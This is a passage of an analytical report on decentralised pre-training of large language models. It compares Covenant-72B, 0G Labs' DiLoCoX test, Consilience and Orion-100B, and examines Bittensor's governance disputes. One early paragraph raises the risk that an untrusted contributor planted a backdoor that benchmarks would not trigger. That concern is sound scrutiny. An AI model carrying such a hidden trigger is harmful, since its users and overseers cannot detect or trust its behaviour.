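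Other open projects have also skipped such work, but some tell their users so. The Marin Project states on the page for its 8-billion-parameter model that the model has had no safety tuning or evaluation, and recommends caution. LLM360 warns that K2-V2's base model is "not optimized for safety".

Strangers supplied the updates to Covenant-72B, so there is an added risk that one of them planted a backdoor. Good benchmark scores cannot rule this out, because ordinary benchmark questions would almost certainly not contain the secret trigger. Testing for a backdoor is difficult without knowing the trigger, and Lidin and colleagues do not report trying.

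## 0G Labs' 107-billion-parameter run and the claim to be largest

About two weeks after the announcement of Covenant-72B, 0G Labs said it had already trained a larger model. The company, which develops blockchain infrastructure for AI, reported training a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with the mobile operator China Mobile. According to MEXC's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026), a repost of a news article, 0G said its model was 48% larger than Covenant-72B and called it the largest decentralised AI system documented so far.

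The July date is wrong. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported the experiment in June 2025, and 0G Labs (2025) announced the paper in a press release in July. Six of the paper's nine authors, including the first, worked for a China Mobile subsidiary, and the other three worked for 0G.

0G's experiment used a larger model than Covenant-72B. But the experiment lasted only 4,000 steps, on a network that the researchers had slowed with software, and 0G has not released the resulting model. Whether it was the largest run depends on what counts as training a model.

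### How DiLoCoX works

Each peer in the Covenant-72B run held a complete copy of the model. Qi and colleagues could not do this because their 107-billion-parameter model took up 428 gigabytes at full precision, and a machine with eight of their 40-gigabyte chips had only 320 gigabytes of memory.

They therefore divided the model by layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. One chip computes the first few layers and passes its results to the chip that holds the next few, and so on. The gradients pass back through the chips in reverse order. Each group of chips holds one full copy of the model, and the copies train on different text, as in DiLoCo. After several inner steps, each chip computes the pseudo-gradient for its own layers and averages it with those from the chips that hold the same layers in the other copies.

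The exchange would still take too long. Qi and colleagues estimate that three sites training a 100-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit-per-second links would compute for about eight minutes and then spend about 71 minutes on each exchange. DiLoCoX shortens the wait in two ways.

The first is to keep training during the exchange:

1. At the end of round 1, each chip starts sending its pseudo-gradient in the background.
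2. It trains through round 2 without waiting for the others.
3. At the end of round 2, it applies the average from round 1 and starts sending the pseudo-gradient from round 2.

The chips never stop if an exchange takes less time than a round, but every shared update arrives one round late. Qi and colleagues assume that pseudo-gradients change little from one round to the next, so that an old one is nearly as good as a new one.

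The second is compression. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. DiLoCoX replaces the update A for a matrix of m rows and n columns with the product of two thinner matrices:

A ≈ P · Q,

where P has m rows and r columns, and Q has r rows and n columns. A chip then sends r · (m + n) numbers instead of m · n. This is a low-rank approximation, and r is its rank. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, the rank of 2,048 that Qi and colleagues started with halves the amount of data. DiLoCoX then rounds each number to 4 bits. Like SparseLoCo, it saves what the compression left out and adds it to a later update.

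Qi and colleagues rejected top-k selection, the basis of SparseLoCo, because it does not work with AllReduce. They also expected updates to become simpler as training progressed, so they let the rank fall over time and adjusted the number of inner steps H with the formula

H = H₁ · (r₁ − r) / r₁,

where H₁ and r₁ are the starting values. This is probably a misprint. If the rank fell by a tenth, the formula would cut the interval from 125 steps to 12.5, and if the rank stayed the same, the interval would be zero.

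### What the experiment measured

The model was a version of Qwen1.5, a design from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 78 layers instead of 80 to fit into memory. Qi and colleagues trained it from scratch on 160 Nvidia A800 chips in 20 machines, using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words.

A Linux program limited the connections to 1 gigabit per second, nine times the upload speed that the Covenant-72B team assumed. The limit applied to the exchange between copies of the model, while the traffic that pipeline parallelism sends between layers at every step apparently ran at full speed. The experiment therefore tested slow links between clusters that each had a fast internal network. 0G Labs' *Beyond Centralized Limits* nevertheless calls the result the first "globally distributed" model of more than 100 billion parameters.

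The table shows the loss after 4,000 steps and the speed on the slowed network. It includes two versions of DiLoCoX, each with one component removed, and CocktailSGD, the older method that selects and rounds values.

| Method | Final loss | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| AllReduce after every step | 3.90 | 10.4 |
| DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 3,728 |
| DiLoCoX without the delayed exchange | 4.15 | 2,197 |
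| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |
| CocktailSGD | 5.23 | 2,427 |

DiLoCoX's loss was 0.30, or 7.7%, higher than AllReduce's, a difference Qi and colleagues call negligible. It raises perplexity by about 35%, from 49.4 to 66.7. By comparison, SparseLoCo's loss was 0.9% higher than that of ordinary training in its largest controlled test, with a two-billion-parameter model.

Removing the compression lowered the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.05 for removing the delay. Removing the delay also made training 41% slower, so the delay seems a worthwhile tradeoff.

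The gap might narrow in a longer run. The copies exchanged updates every 125 steps, only 32 times in all, which left little time for the saved remainders to reach the model. SparseLoCo's small experiments had the same weakness. Nobody has published a longer DiLoCoX run that would settle this.

The team also trained OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, for the same number of steps. The loss was 4.06 with AllReduce, 4.27 with DiLoCoX and 5.37 with OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of DiLoCo. The comparison put OpenDiLoCo at a disadvantage because Qi and colleagues set every method to the same overall compression, and OpenDiLoCo could reach that level only by exchanging updates every 500 steps, or eight times in the whole run.

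The small model trained with AllReduce also ended with a lower loss than the 107-billion-parameter model trained with DiLoCoX, 4.06 against 4.20. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But a fully trained model with 82 times as many parameters should have a much lower loss, so the large model had barely begun to learn.

### How much text the model saw

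Qi and colleagues do not give the number of tokens, but the speeds they report allow an estimate of how many each step covered. If two copies of the model shared one slowed link, each would send 428 gigabytes per step with AllReduce, which takes 57 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. At 10.4 tokens per second, a step would cover about 35,600 tokens. The same calculation for the small model gives about 31,000, which is close enough to suggest that the assumption is roughly right.

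On that basis, 4,000 steps covered 125 to 140 million tokens, about one pass through WikiText-103. Covenant-72B's peers processed about 8,000 times as much text. The 107-billion-parameter run therefore took about 8 or 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, between 1/6,000 and 1/5,000 of Covenant-72B's total.

A run of that size would have taken about ten hours with DiLoCoX and about five months with AllReduce on the slowed network, so the researchers probably measured AllReduce's final loss at full network speed. This would not affect the loss, because network speed changes only how long training takes.

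Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, noticed within days of the paper's publication that it gave no token count. He concluded that the researchers had not strictly trained a full model of more than 100 billion parameters but had "substantially de-risked" training at that scale. That description is fair, because the experiment showed that the software worked with a model of this size and that the loss fell at a useful speed over a slow link.

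0G later conceded most of this in a March 2026 blog post, 0G's *DiLoCoX*. The company opens the post by claiming to have been nine months ahead of Covenant-72B, but further down it describes the experiment as "a proof-of-concept run, not production-scale training" and acknowledges that the slow network was simulated.

### What "357 times" means

0G often says in its publicity that DiLoCoX is 357 times as efficient as AllReduce. The figure is the ratio of their speeds on the same slow link, 3,728 and 10.4 tokens per second. AllReduce spends nearly all its time sending data on that link, which it would not do in a data centre with fast links.

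A speedup like this depends on the link as much as on the method. With 20 peers uploading at 110 megabits per second, AllReduce at full precision would need about 11 hours for each step of Covenant-72B. SparseLoCo would average 65 seconds per step at the same stated speeds, making it about 600 times as fast. This larger ratio doesn't show that SparseLoCo is better than DiLoCoX, because this example has a slower link and a different number of copies.

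Most of DiLoCoX's speedup comes from DiLoCo's idea of exchanging updates rarely. Without compression, DiLoCoX was 112 times as fast as AllReduce, and compression multiplied that speed by 3.2.

In absolute terms, 3,728 tokens per second is slow enough that processing 1.1 trillion tokens would take more than nine years. Covenant-72B's 20 peers had at least 160 chips between them, the same number as in the DiLoCoX test, and together processed about 186,000 tokens per second, or 50 times as many, including the pauses for exchanges.

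Newer chips and a smaller model account for a factor of about ten. A B200 has about seven times the maximum speed of an A800, and Covenant-72B needs a third less computing per token. The remaining factor of nearly five comes from how well each run used its chips. Covenant-72B's peers reached about 22% of their maximum speed, counting the pauses, while the DiLoCoX test reached about 5%. Covenant-72B's peers may have had faster connections than its team reported, which could account for some of this difference.

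### Two compression figures that do not compare

0G gives DiLoCoX's compression as 1,000-fold, and Lidin and colleagues give Covenant-72B's as 146-fold. The two teams counted differently. The 1,000-fold figure includes the savings from exchanging updates only every 125 steps:

125 (inner steps) × 2 (low rank) × 4 (from 16 bits to 4) = 1,000.

The 146-fold figure covers a single exchange and leaves out the 30 inner steps before it. It also starts from 32-bit values, while 0G's figure starts from 16-bit values. The next table compares both on the same basis, starting from 32-bit values.

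| | DiLoCoX | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Compression of one update | 16-fold | 146-fold |
| Inner steps per exchange | 125 | 30 |
| Both combined | 2,000-fold | about 4,400-fold |

SparseLoCo thus compresses more by either measure, but it doesn't necessarily put less strain on a connection, because each peer must download every other peer's update separately. For a model of Covenant-72B's size with 20 copies, a SparseLoCo peer would upload about 0.07 gigabytes and download 1.26 per inner step. With DiLoCoX's settings and AllReduce, each copy would transfer about 0.28 gigabytes each way, so SparseLoCo would need about a quarter of the upload capacity but more than four times the download capacity.

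0G's own comparison of the two projects leaves out the 1,000-fold figure but contains another mismatch. 0G lists "357x vs AllReduce" beside Covenant-72B's 146-fold compression under communication efficiency, although the first is a ratio of training speeds and the second is a ratio of file sizes.

### Peer review, cost and verification

The article that MEXC reposted calls the DiLoCoX paper peer-reviewed. The paper is posted on an online archive that does not peer-review submissions, and it lists no journal or conference that accepted it.

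A reviewer would probably have asked for corrections to the theory. Qi and colleagues use ω² for the largest share of an update that compression can destroy, measured by squared length, and arrive at

ω² = 1 − (r / d) · 2^(−q),

where d is the size of the uncompressed update and q is the number of bits per value. By this formula, more bits mean more damage. With no reduction in rank, the limit would be 94% for 4 bits and 99.6% for 8. One step earlier in the same proof, the researchers put the loss from rounding at 2^(−q), which gives a much more sensible 6% and 0.4%. 0G also says that the paper proves the effect of the delay to be negligible, but the final result has no separate term for the delay. The measured increase of 0.05 in the loss is better evidence.

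The claim of 95% lower costs has even less support. The reposted article attributes the figure to Forbes, and Qi and colleagues report no costs. The training speeds they report make such a saving implausible for this experiment. An efficient data centre might run the same chips at 35% of their maximum speed, seven times the share that DiLoCoX reached. DiLoCoX would therefore need about seven times as many chip-hours for the same training. To be 95% cheaper, each of its chip-hours would have to cost less than 1% of the data centre's price.

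0G also argues that Gauntlet's financial incentives are a weaker guarantee of honest work than trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can certify which program ran. In DL Research's interview *0G Labs VP on making decentralised AI a public good*, the company's vice-president Jake Salerno describes DiLoCoX as a launched model "built through verified decentralised training". But Qi and colleagues describe no verification of this kind, and no outside participants whose work would have needed it. 0G is therefore comparing Gauntlet, which handled months of unvetted work, with a system that the 107-billion-parameter run did not use.

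### The promised retraining and 0GM-1.0

*Beyond Centralized Limits* had promised full transparency about the model's data and weights (its trained parameters). In March 2026, 0G's answer to whether people could download the model was "Not yet". The company said it was retraining the model with more data and open participation, and would publish the weights and checkpoints when it finished.

In May the company released a different model, 0GM-1.0, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. 0G Labs' *0G's first proprietary AI model is live* (2026) presents it as the first model that the company had trained, deployed and served through its own systems. That wording implies that the 107-billion-parameter model was still unfinished, and no later release of its weights is known.

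0GM-1.0 is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, so most of its ability comes from Alibaba's training. 0G also writes that "pre-training" took place on its own network, which is hard to reconcile with fine-tuning Qwen unless 0G means additional training on top of Alibaba's model. On the MMLU-Pro exam, 0G reports 77.6 for 0GM-1.0, 75.8 for the original Qwen model and 41.8 for Covenant-72B, so Alibaba's model accounts for 34 of the 36 points by which 0GM-1.0 leads Covenant-72B. The largest improvement over Qwen was on the AIME mathematics competition, where the score rose from 70.0 to 83.3, or four more correct answers out of 30.

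The release is useful to people who want a small, capable model, but it is not evidence that 0G can train a large model from scratch over the internet.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

Covenant AI had two more direct predecessors. One was the company Prime Intellect, which organised the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens across five countries and three continents. The run used up to 112 H100 chips. They were busy 96% of the time when all the participants were in the United States, but only 83% when the participants were on different continents.

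Nous Research, another AI company, organised the training of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. The run used Psyche, a network that coordinates machines through the Solana blockchain. The peers used DeMo, so they exchanged compressed updates after every step.

Nous Research claims in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that Consilience was the largest distributed pre-training run ever, by both parameters and amount of text. The company then ended the run and moved on to smaller experiments to find better training text and settings. The run had shown that Psyche could handle training at this size, but the model scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Developers have since treated Consilience mainly as a record to beat.

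Neither Nous Research nor Lidin and colleagues mention DiLoCoX when they claim their records. In December 2025, before Covenant-72B was complete, Epoch AI also left DiLoCoX out of its list of the largest decentralised runs, which named INTELLECT-1, Consilience and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research. Epoch AI had looked at more than 100 papers on the subject and ranked runs by the amount of computation they used, which was tiny for the DiLoCoX test.

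### A larger run over the real internet

In 2026 Macrocosmos, which develops another Bittensor project, trained a model with 100 billion parameters over real internet connections. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says this was, to the company's knowledge, the largest distributed pre-training run over the open internet. The run used 48 A100 chips in five American data centres. The chips held three copies of the model, each split across 16 chips.

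Orion-100B went further than DiLoCoX by also sending the traffic between layers over the internet, so each participant needed only one chip. This traffic is much harder to reduce than the occasional exchange of updates, because every training step depends on it. Macrocosmos shrank each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes by training the model to pass on a much shorter list of numbers. During the training phases, the chips ran at 31% of their maximum speed, about 65% as fast as Cruz estimates they would have run side by side.

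The run lasted about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, before Macrocosmos stopped it because of the cost. The company chose and rented all the chips itself, and lists open participation as a later step. As Cruz says, the run was a test of the system, like the DiLoCoX experiment.

Cruz criticises the cost of joining the Covenant-72B run. A machine with eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, whereas 16 A100s, enough for one copy of Orion-100B, cost $20 an hour at $1.25 each. Taking part is therefore cheaper with A100s, but each operation costs about 44% more at full speed, because eight B200s have 3.6 times the maximum speed of 16 A100s for 2.5 times the price.

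### What "largest" can mean

The table compares the five runs. The operation counts are six times the parameters times the tokens, and the two DiLoCoX figures depend on the token estimate above.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (FLOP) | Network | Who could join | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | internet | approved participants | yes |
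| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | internet | approved participants | yes |
| DiLoCoX test | 107 billion | about 0.13 billion | about 9 × 10¹⁹ | simulated | nobody from outside | no |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | internet | anyone with the hardware | yes |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | internet | nobody from outside | none announced |

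0G's 107-billion-parameter run has the most parameters, but it was a short test on a simulated network. Orion-100B is the largest model trained over real internet connections, but its run stopped after a thousandth of the usual amount of text. Covenant-72B is the largest of these models trained over the internet on enough text to be useful, and the largest with open entry.

A parameter count alone is a poor measure, because creating a large untrained model takes almost no effort. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* reproduces the description of a 110-billion-parameter model intended for subnet 3. That model is larger than 0G's, but its parameters were still random numbers then. The number of training tokens per parameter is more informative. Covenant-72B was trained on about 15 tokens per parameter and Consilience on about 30, while Orion-100B was trained on about one token for every 90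 parameters and the DiLoCoX test on about one for every 800.

Consilience holds the record for training text, with 1.2 trillion tokens to Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion. It may also hold the record for computing, which Lidin and colleagues claim for Covenant-72B. The table's figure of 2.9 × 10²³ operations for Consilience is based on their token count, but Epoch AI gives a range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ for the three runs on its list. The upper figure must be for Consilience, since the Pluralis model would have needed more than 12 trillion tokens to reach it. If that figure is right, Consilience used about a quarter more computing than Covenant-72B.

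The difference could come from adding separate runs together. Psyche Foundation offers at least two 40-billion-parameter Consilience models for download, and Lidin and colleagues counted only the first run. In that case, Covenant-72B would still be the largest single run by computing used. This seems the more likely reading, but Epoch AI does not show how it reached its figure.

Pluralis-8B, a later and much smaller model, leads by number of machines. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, contributed to its training, while Covenant-72B had at least 70 registered peers. The Pluralis-8B machines processed 500 billion tokens over 40 days, which comes to about 2.6 × 10²² operations, a little over a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total.

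## Who controlled the run

When pre-training ended, The Tao Daily wrote that the run had "no central datacenter, no single owner, and no gatekeeping". A project can meet some of these descriptions without meeting all of them. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of concentration on blockchains, cites work in which Ovezik and colleagues rate a blockchain separately on eight layers, including hardware, network, governance and geography, because control can be widely spread in one layer and concentrated in another. Control of Covenant-72B also needs to be assessed in parts, because one group supplied the chips and another made the decisions.

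### Where the chips were

Nobody has published the peers' locations. Covenant AI describes participants around the world, but Lidin and colleagues name no countries, operators or data centres. They counted peers from the blockchain, which records identities but not locations. Prime Intellect, by contrast, reported that INTELLECT-1's machines were in five countries. Two Covenant-72B peers would have exchanged updates through Cloudflare whether they were in the same building or on different continents, so the training results don't show where the peers were either.

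Each peer needed eight B200s, Nvidia's flagship data-centre chips at the time, so the machines were almost certainly in data centres, though not all wired together in one. The connections may not have been home-grade, since exchanging updates in the reported 70 seconds would have required at least 4.3 gigabits per second. Press accounts often got the machines wrong. BlockEden.xyz described contributors with "commodity GPUs and regular home internet connections" who trained the model "without a single data center", and TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* also refers to "commodity hardware".

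### Who could join

*Templar's Exit*, an article on the anonymous blog Own Your Mind, prices a B200 at $30,000 to $40,000, so eight would cost $240,000 to $320,000. The article concludes that the run was decentralised between research labs, not individuals.

Peer owners could rent GPUs instead of buying them, which lowered the barrier to taking part. At the prices of early March to mid-April 2026, eight B200s cost about $18 to $40 an hour, or $440 to $950 a day. Renting them for all 91 days of training rounds would have cost $40,000 to $86,000. Targon, another Bittensor subnet, lists a target payment to suppliers of $4.20 an hour per B200, with a minimum of eight chips. A skilled individual could therefore have afforded to take part for a few days, at the risk of earning nothing if their updates ranked poorly. But if many peers rented from the same few companies, the hardware was more concentrated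 than the number of peers suggests.

Eight B200s were more a practical requirement than an admission rule. Templar Research wrote that participants needed them, or something equivalent, "to be competitive". A slower machine could not do enough training within a round to rank well, and whenever Covenant AI shortened the rounds, ranking well required a faster machine. For Templar-1B, a single H100 had been enough. Templar Research said it was working to reduce the hardware requirement in later runs.

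The organisers also let at most 20 updates into the model per round. Scores decided which ones, so The Tao Daily is right that there was no gatekeeping if gatekeeping means personal approval. However, a 21st peer's update would have been left out of that round even if it was good. Lidin and colleagues do not explain the limit, but each additional peer increases the amount all the others must download.

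### What the figure of 70 counts

Lidin and colleagues counted identity numbers on the blockchain, each of which is a place on the subnet. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) gives a limit of 256 places per subnet. Lidin and colleagues' lower bound of 70 allows for identity numbers that changed hands, but not for owners who held several.

Someone with five machines could register five peers, and Gauntlet's test for copying would not catch this as long as each machine did its own training. The squared payments only partly discourage it. The number of owners could therefore be above or below 70, and the count does not support BlockEden.xyz's description of "70 independent contributors".

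Even if the 70 peers all had different owners, they may not have contributed equally. Each round added an average of 16.9 updates to the model. If 15 peers had contributed to every round, they would have supplied 89% of the updates, and the other 55 peers the remaining 11%.

Public records could narrow this down. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) used daily records of which wallets took part in each subnet and what they earned. The same records for subnet 3 during the run would show how many wallets the peers used and how unequal the wallets' earnings were. They would not show how many people were involved, because one person can have several wallets.

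### Who chose and carried the updates

In Gauntlet's 2025 design, the validator with the largest stake supplied both the saved copies of the model and the list of peers whose updates counted. Templar Research describes much the same arrangement for Covenant-72B's saved copies. Lidin and colleagues write that "a validator" selects the contributors and broadcasts its selection. They do not mention stake in that passage, but this was probably the same validator that supplied the saved copies.

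The name of the validator's operator is not public. Templar Research writes, "we've experienced validator instability," and says it made improvements, which suggests that Covenant AI ran the validator or at least maintained its software.

Owners could change the software on their own machines, so they could technically ignore the list. But a peer that averaged a different set of updates would end the round with a different model, fail the synchronisation check and lose pay. So the leading validator could have excluded a peer for any reason, and the others would have had to accept the decision or leave the run.

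They would have had some chance of noticing favouritism, because every participant could read the peers' updates and another validator could score an excluded update for itself. Yellow's *Bittensor’s Decentralized AI Network Is Growing, But Who Actually Controls It?* argues that validators' judgement matters more on subnets where good work is hard to measure. On Subnet 3, the loss was a fairly objective measure. But scores vary with the text and peers a validator happens to pick, so mild favouritism could have looked like random variation.

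Each peer had its own storage folder, but Cloudflare hosted them all. In the Gauntlet paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that this made the system dependent on the cloud provider's reliability. A long failure at Cloudflare would have stopped the exchange for everyone. The storage interface was standard and other companies support it, so the project could have moved to another provider, though probably with an interruption.

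### Who set the recipe

Covenant AI chose the model's design, training text and settings. During the run, it changed both learning rates, the rewards and the training text. Lidin and colleagues do not mention the peers voting on any of these decisions.

Covenant AI had more control over the outer learning rate than over the inner one. If a peer had still used an outer rate of 1 after the change, it would have moved its model further than the validator moved its own, and the two models would no longer have matched. The inner rate was closer to a recommendation, because validators saw only the finished update. A peer's owner who found a better inner rate could use it and perhaps rank higher.

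Central direction of this kind is normal in training a language model, and somebody had to respond when the loss stopped falling. But it limits what the run can show about power over AI. Clark writes that distributed training could shift the frontier of AI from single large companies to "a larger federated collective". In this run, a collective supplied the chips but did not decide how to use them. Even TAO Daily, which is enthusiastic about Bittensor, contrasts the open competition that followed on subnet 3 with "a single team's coordination" under Covenant AI.

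### Who issued the payments

Bittensor creates new coins automatically and divides them by fixed rules. According to Maymin, who co-owns another Bittensor project, 41% of a subnet's coins go to its miners, 41% to its validators and 18% to its owner, which for subnet 3 was Covenant AI.

The subnet's leadership could also withhold the miners' share of the coins. TAO Daily reports that subnet 3 burned (destroyed) 50% of that share during the Covenant-72B run. If so, the miners together received about 20.5% of the subnet's coins, slightly more than the owner's 18% and half as much as the validators. The article dates the end of training to late March, more than a month too late, so its 50% figure is worth checking against the blockchain.

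The rules for subnet 3's income changed during training. When training began in September 2025, each subnet's share of new coins depended on the market price of its own coin. In November, Bittensor switched to a formula based on how much TAO investors were adding to each subnet, minus withdrawals. Peers' pay therefore depended heavily on investors who had no part in the training. Maymin found that the coins issued to different subnets varied by a factor of 77. On 14 December, the total issued to all subnets halved, from about 7,200 TAO a day to 3,600.

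A small group of operators runs the Bittensor blockchain. Bittensor's documentation describes a system called proof of authority, in which only approved operators can add blocks of transactions, and a block becomes final when operators holding more than two thirds of the voting weight agree. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, controls this system. Bittensor's developers plan to hand the operators' work to elected validators, which would end the foundation's direct control.

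*Own Your Mind* reports that the foundation used its power to halt the network in July 2024. *SoK* (2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, accepts that the Bittensor team meant to protect users when it responded to an attack that exploited third-party software, but argues that the response showed how much central control the team held.

### How concentrated Bittensor's stake and rewards are

Validators vote with their stake on how much each miner earns, so a few large holders could control a subnet's payments. Lui and Sun of FLock.io, another blockchain-based AI company, measured how stake and rewards were distributed. Their data cover all 64 subnets active at the time and 121,567 wallets, from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025.

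In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Lui and Sun conclude that a few wallets could take control.

The percentages make control look more concentrated than it was, partly because they include miners, who do not vote on scores. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. The wallet counts also appear to include everyone who took part over the two years, since some subnets have 10,000 to 20,000 wallets but only 256 places at a time. In a subnet with 15,000 wallets, the top 1% is 150 wallets.

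The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all holders' shares, is more informative here because small holders barely affect it. It also shows that stake was highly concentrated. The median index for stake was 0.089, about the same as if eleven holders had equal shares (1 / 11 ≈ 0.091), in which case any six of them would have a majority.

Rewards were spread much more evenly among miners than among validators. The median Gini coefficient across subnets was 0.50 for miners' rewards and 0.98 for validators', where 0 means that everyone receives the same and 1 means that one wallet receives everything.

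Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with their performance scores (0.1 to 0.3). They take this as evidence that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. Higher rewards could also lead to larger stakes, because miners often reinvest their earnings as stake, as Maymin points out. On subnet 3, Gauntlet's formula for a peer's score did not include the peer's own stake.

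Lui and Sun's data end seven months before Covenant-72B's training began. They also end the day before Bittensor introduced a separate coin for each subnet, a change Lui and Sun expected to affect concentration. Their results therefore do not show who held the stake on subnet 3 during the run, though they give good reason to ask.

### Who could stop the run

Several organisations could have interrupted the training. The table gives the most direct way for each and how the others might have continued.

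| Who | How they could stop the training | How others could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | stop supplying text, or switch off the leading validator if it ran it | restart from a published checkpoint with a new organiser |
| Cloudflare | close the storage folders | move to another storage company |
| Opentensor Foundation | halt the blockchain, which also provided the clock for uploads | train without Bittensor and its payments |
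| Owners of most peers | leave at the same time | recruit new peers with the pay that became available |

The leading validator's crashes disrupted the run. The foundation's power became an issue only afterwards. In April 2026, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder Samuel Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to the company's subnets. Steeves had co-written the Gauntlet paper the year before.

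### What the organisers did open up

The defenders' case is strongest on who could join and who owns the result. Unlike in INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, participants could join the run without anyone's approval. Covenant AI also published the weights under a licence that it cannot revoke, so it cannot control who runs the model or trains it further. Gradients, another Bittensor project, has built its own conversational version.

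Lidin and colleagues wrote in the Gauntlet paper that, for simplicity, they had put the leading validator in charge of the checkpoints and the list of peers, and that these "can be decentralized in future iterations". Decentralizing the list seems feasible, because Bittensor already combines several validators' scores to calculate pay and could also use the combined scores to choose the peers. The Covenant-72B report describes no such change.

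Sharing control of the recipe would be harder. All peers must use the same outer learning rate in the same round, so they would need a way to agree on changes quickly. Someone would still have to notice that a change was needed.

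## Covenant AI's break with Bittensor and what subnet 3 did next

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after announcing Covenant-72B. Its founder, Samuel Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that was supposed to be decentralized. Dare also sold about $10 million worth of coins from Covenant AI's subnets. Steeves denied the accusations, and four days later he restarted subnet 3 as Teutonic, a contest between whole models.

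### The rally before the break

The cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained reports that TAO rose by about 90% in March and credits Covenant-72B for the rise. Clark discussed the model in his newsletter on 16 March. A few days later, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said on the All-In Podcast that the project was like a modern version of Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins.

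Both projects pool strangers' machines, but Folding@home's volunteers use ordinary computers and are unpaid, while Covenant-72B's peers earned coins and each needed eight Nvidia data-centre chips. TAO Daily adds that AI coins as a group jumped more than 40% in one day, so investors seem to have been buying the whole sector, not just TAO. Timing is the main evidence that Covenant-72B or Huang's remark caused the rise.

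### Dare's accusations and Steeves's replies

Covenant AI ran subnet 3 for pre-training, subnet 39 for computing power and subnet 81 for fine-tuning. In his exit statement, which The Block reported that evening, Dare called Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie". He accused Steeves of suspending payments to the three subnets, removing the company's power to moderate its own channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete and selling coins to put pressure on it.

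Steeves answered each charge the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote of the payments, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions." He said he had only sold some of his coins in the three subnets, because the subnets were not running and were burning nearly all the coins meant for miners. TAO Daily separately reported that subnet 3 was burning 95% to 100% of these coins.

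The two men may have been describing the same event. Each subnet has its own coin, which investors buy and sell for TAO. A subnet's share of new coins depended on how much TAO investors added or withdrew, so a large enough sale of its coin could sharply cut its income even if no one ordered its suspension.

The amount Steeves sold is disputed. He put it at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. Another subnet owner, who goes by Fish and sided with him, put it at about 5% of Steeves's holdings. These percentages are of different totals, and neither shows how large the sales were relative to the subnets' usual trading, which would determine their effect on income.

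Steeves partly conceded the charge about moderation. He had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in a channel on the chat service Discord because he thought Dare was removing honest criticism. He could therefore overrule a subnet's owner in the owner's own channel. He said he did not know what Dare meant about the infrastructure.

Fish also said that Steeves had built the first versions of subnets 3 and 81 and had given Dare the ownership key to subnet 3 for free. If so, the company had depended on Steeves from the start, which could make Dare look ungrateful but also supports his claim that Steeves had unusual influence.

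### Who can change Bittensor's rules

Steeves did not respond to Dare's broadest accusation, that he effectively controlled the Triumvirate, Bittensor's name for the three people who approve changes to the network. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, they hold three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and their shared account controls software upgrades and other privileged operations. Coin holders have no vote on the blockchain. Leading validators once formed a senate that could vote, but the developers removed it.

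This arrangement matters for Steeves's denial because, although he may have been unable to suspend payments alone, the Triumvirate could do it with an upgrade. Whether Steeves could have done it therefore depends on whether he controls the other signers.

A website called Tao Papers appeared on the day of the exit with material from several whistleblowers. According to Unchained, the site claims that 38 of the 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 were proposed, first signed and deployed from Steeves's infrastructure, and that the other two signers usually approved within minutes. Such quick approval would fit Dare's account, but it would also be normal if the three had already agreed in private, so it doesn't show who made the decisions.

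In May Steeves promised a new voting system by the summer, as TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports. (Const is his online name.) Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), last updated on 3 August, still describes the system as in development. It would work in two stages:

1. A group of about 20 selected people could submit proposals. Two of the Triumvirate's three members would have to approve each one within seven days.
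2. Up to 32 voters, half of them leading subnet owners and half leading validators, could then object. The proposal would take effect automatically after one to two days unless at least 51% voted against it.

With all 32 seats filled, 17 voters would have to object within two days to stop a change. This would be a weak check on the Triumvirate, and any two of its members could still block every proposal. The second stage adds no check until voters fill the seats.

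### What public records can settle

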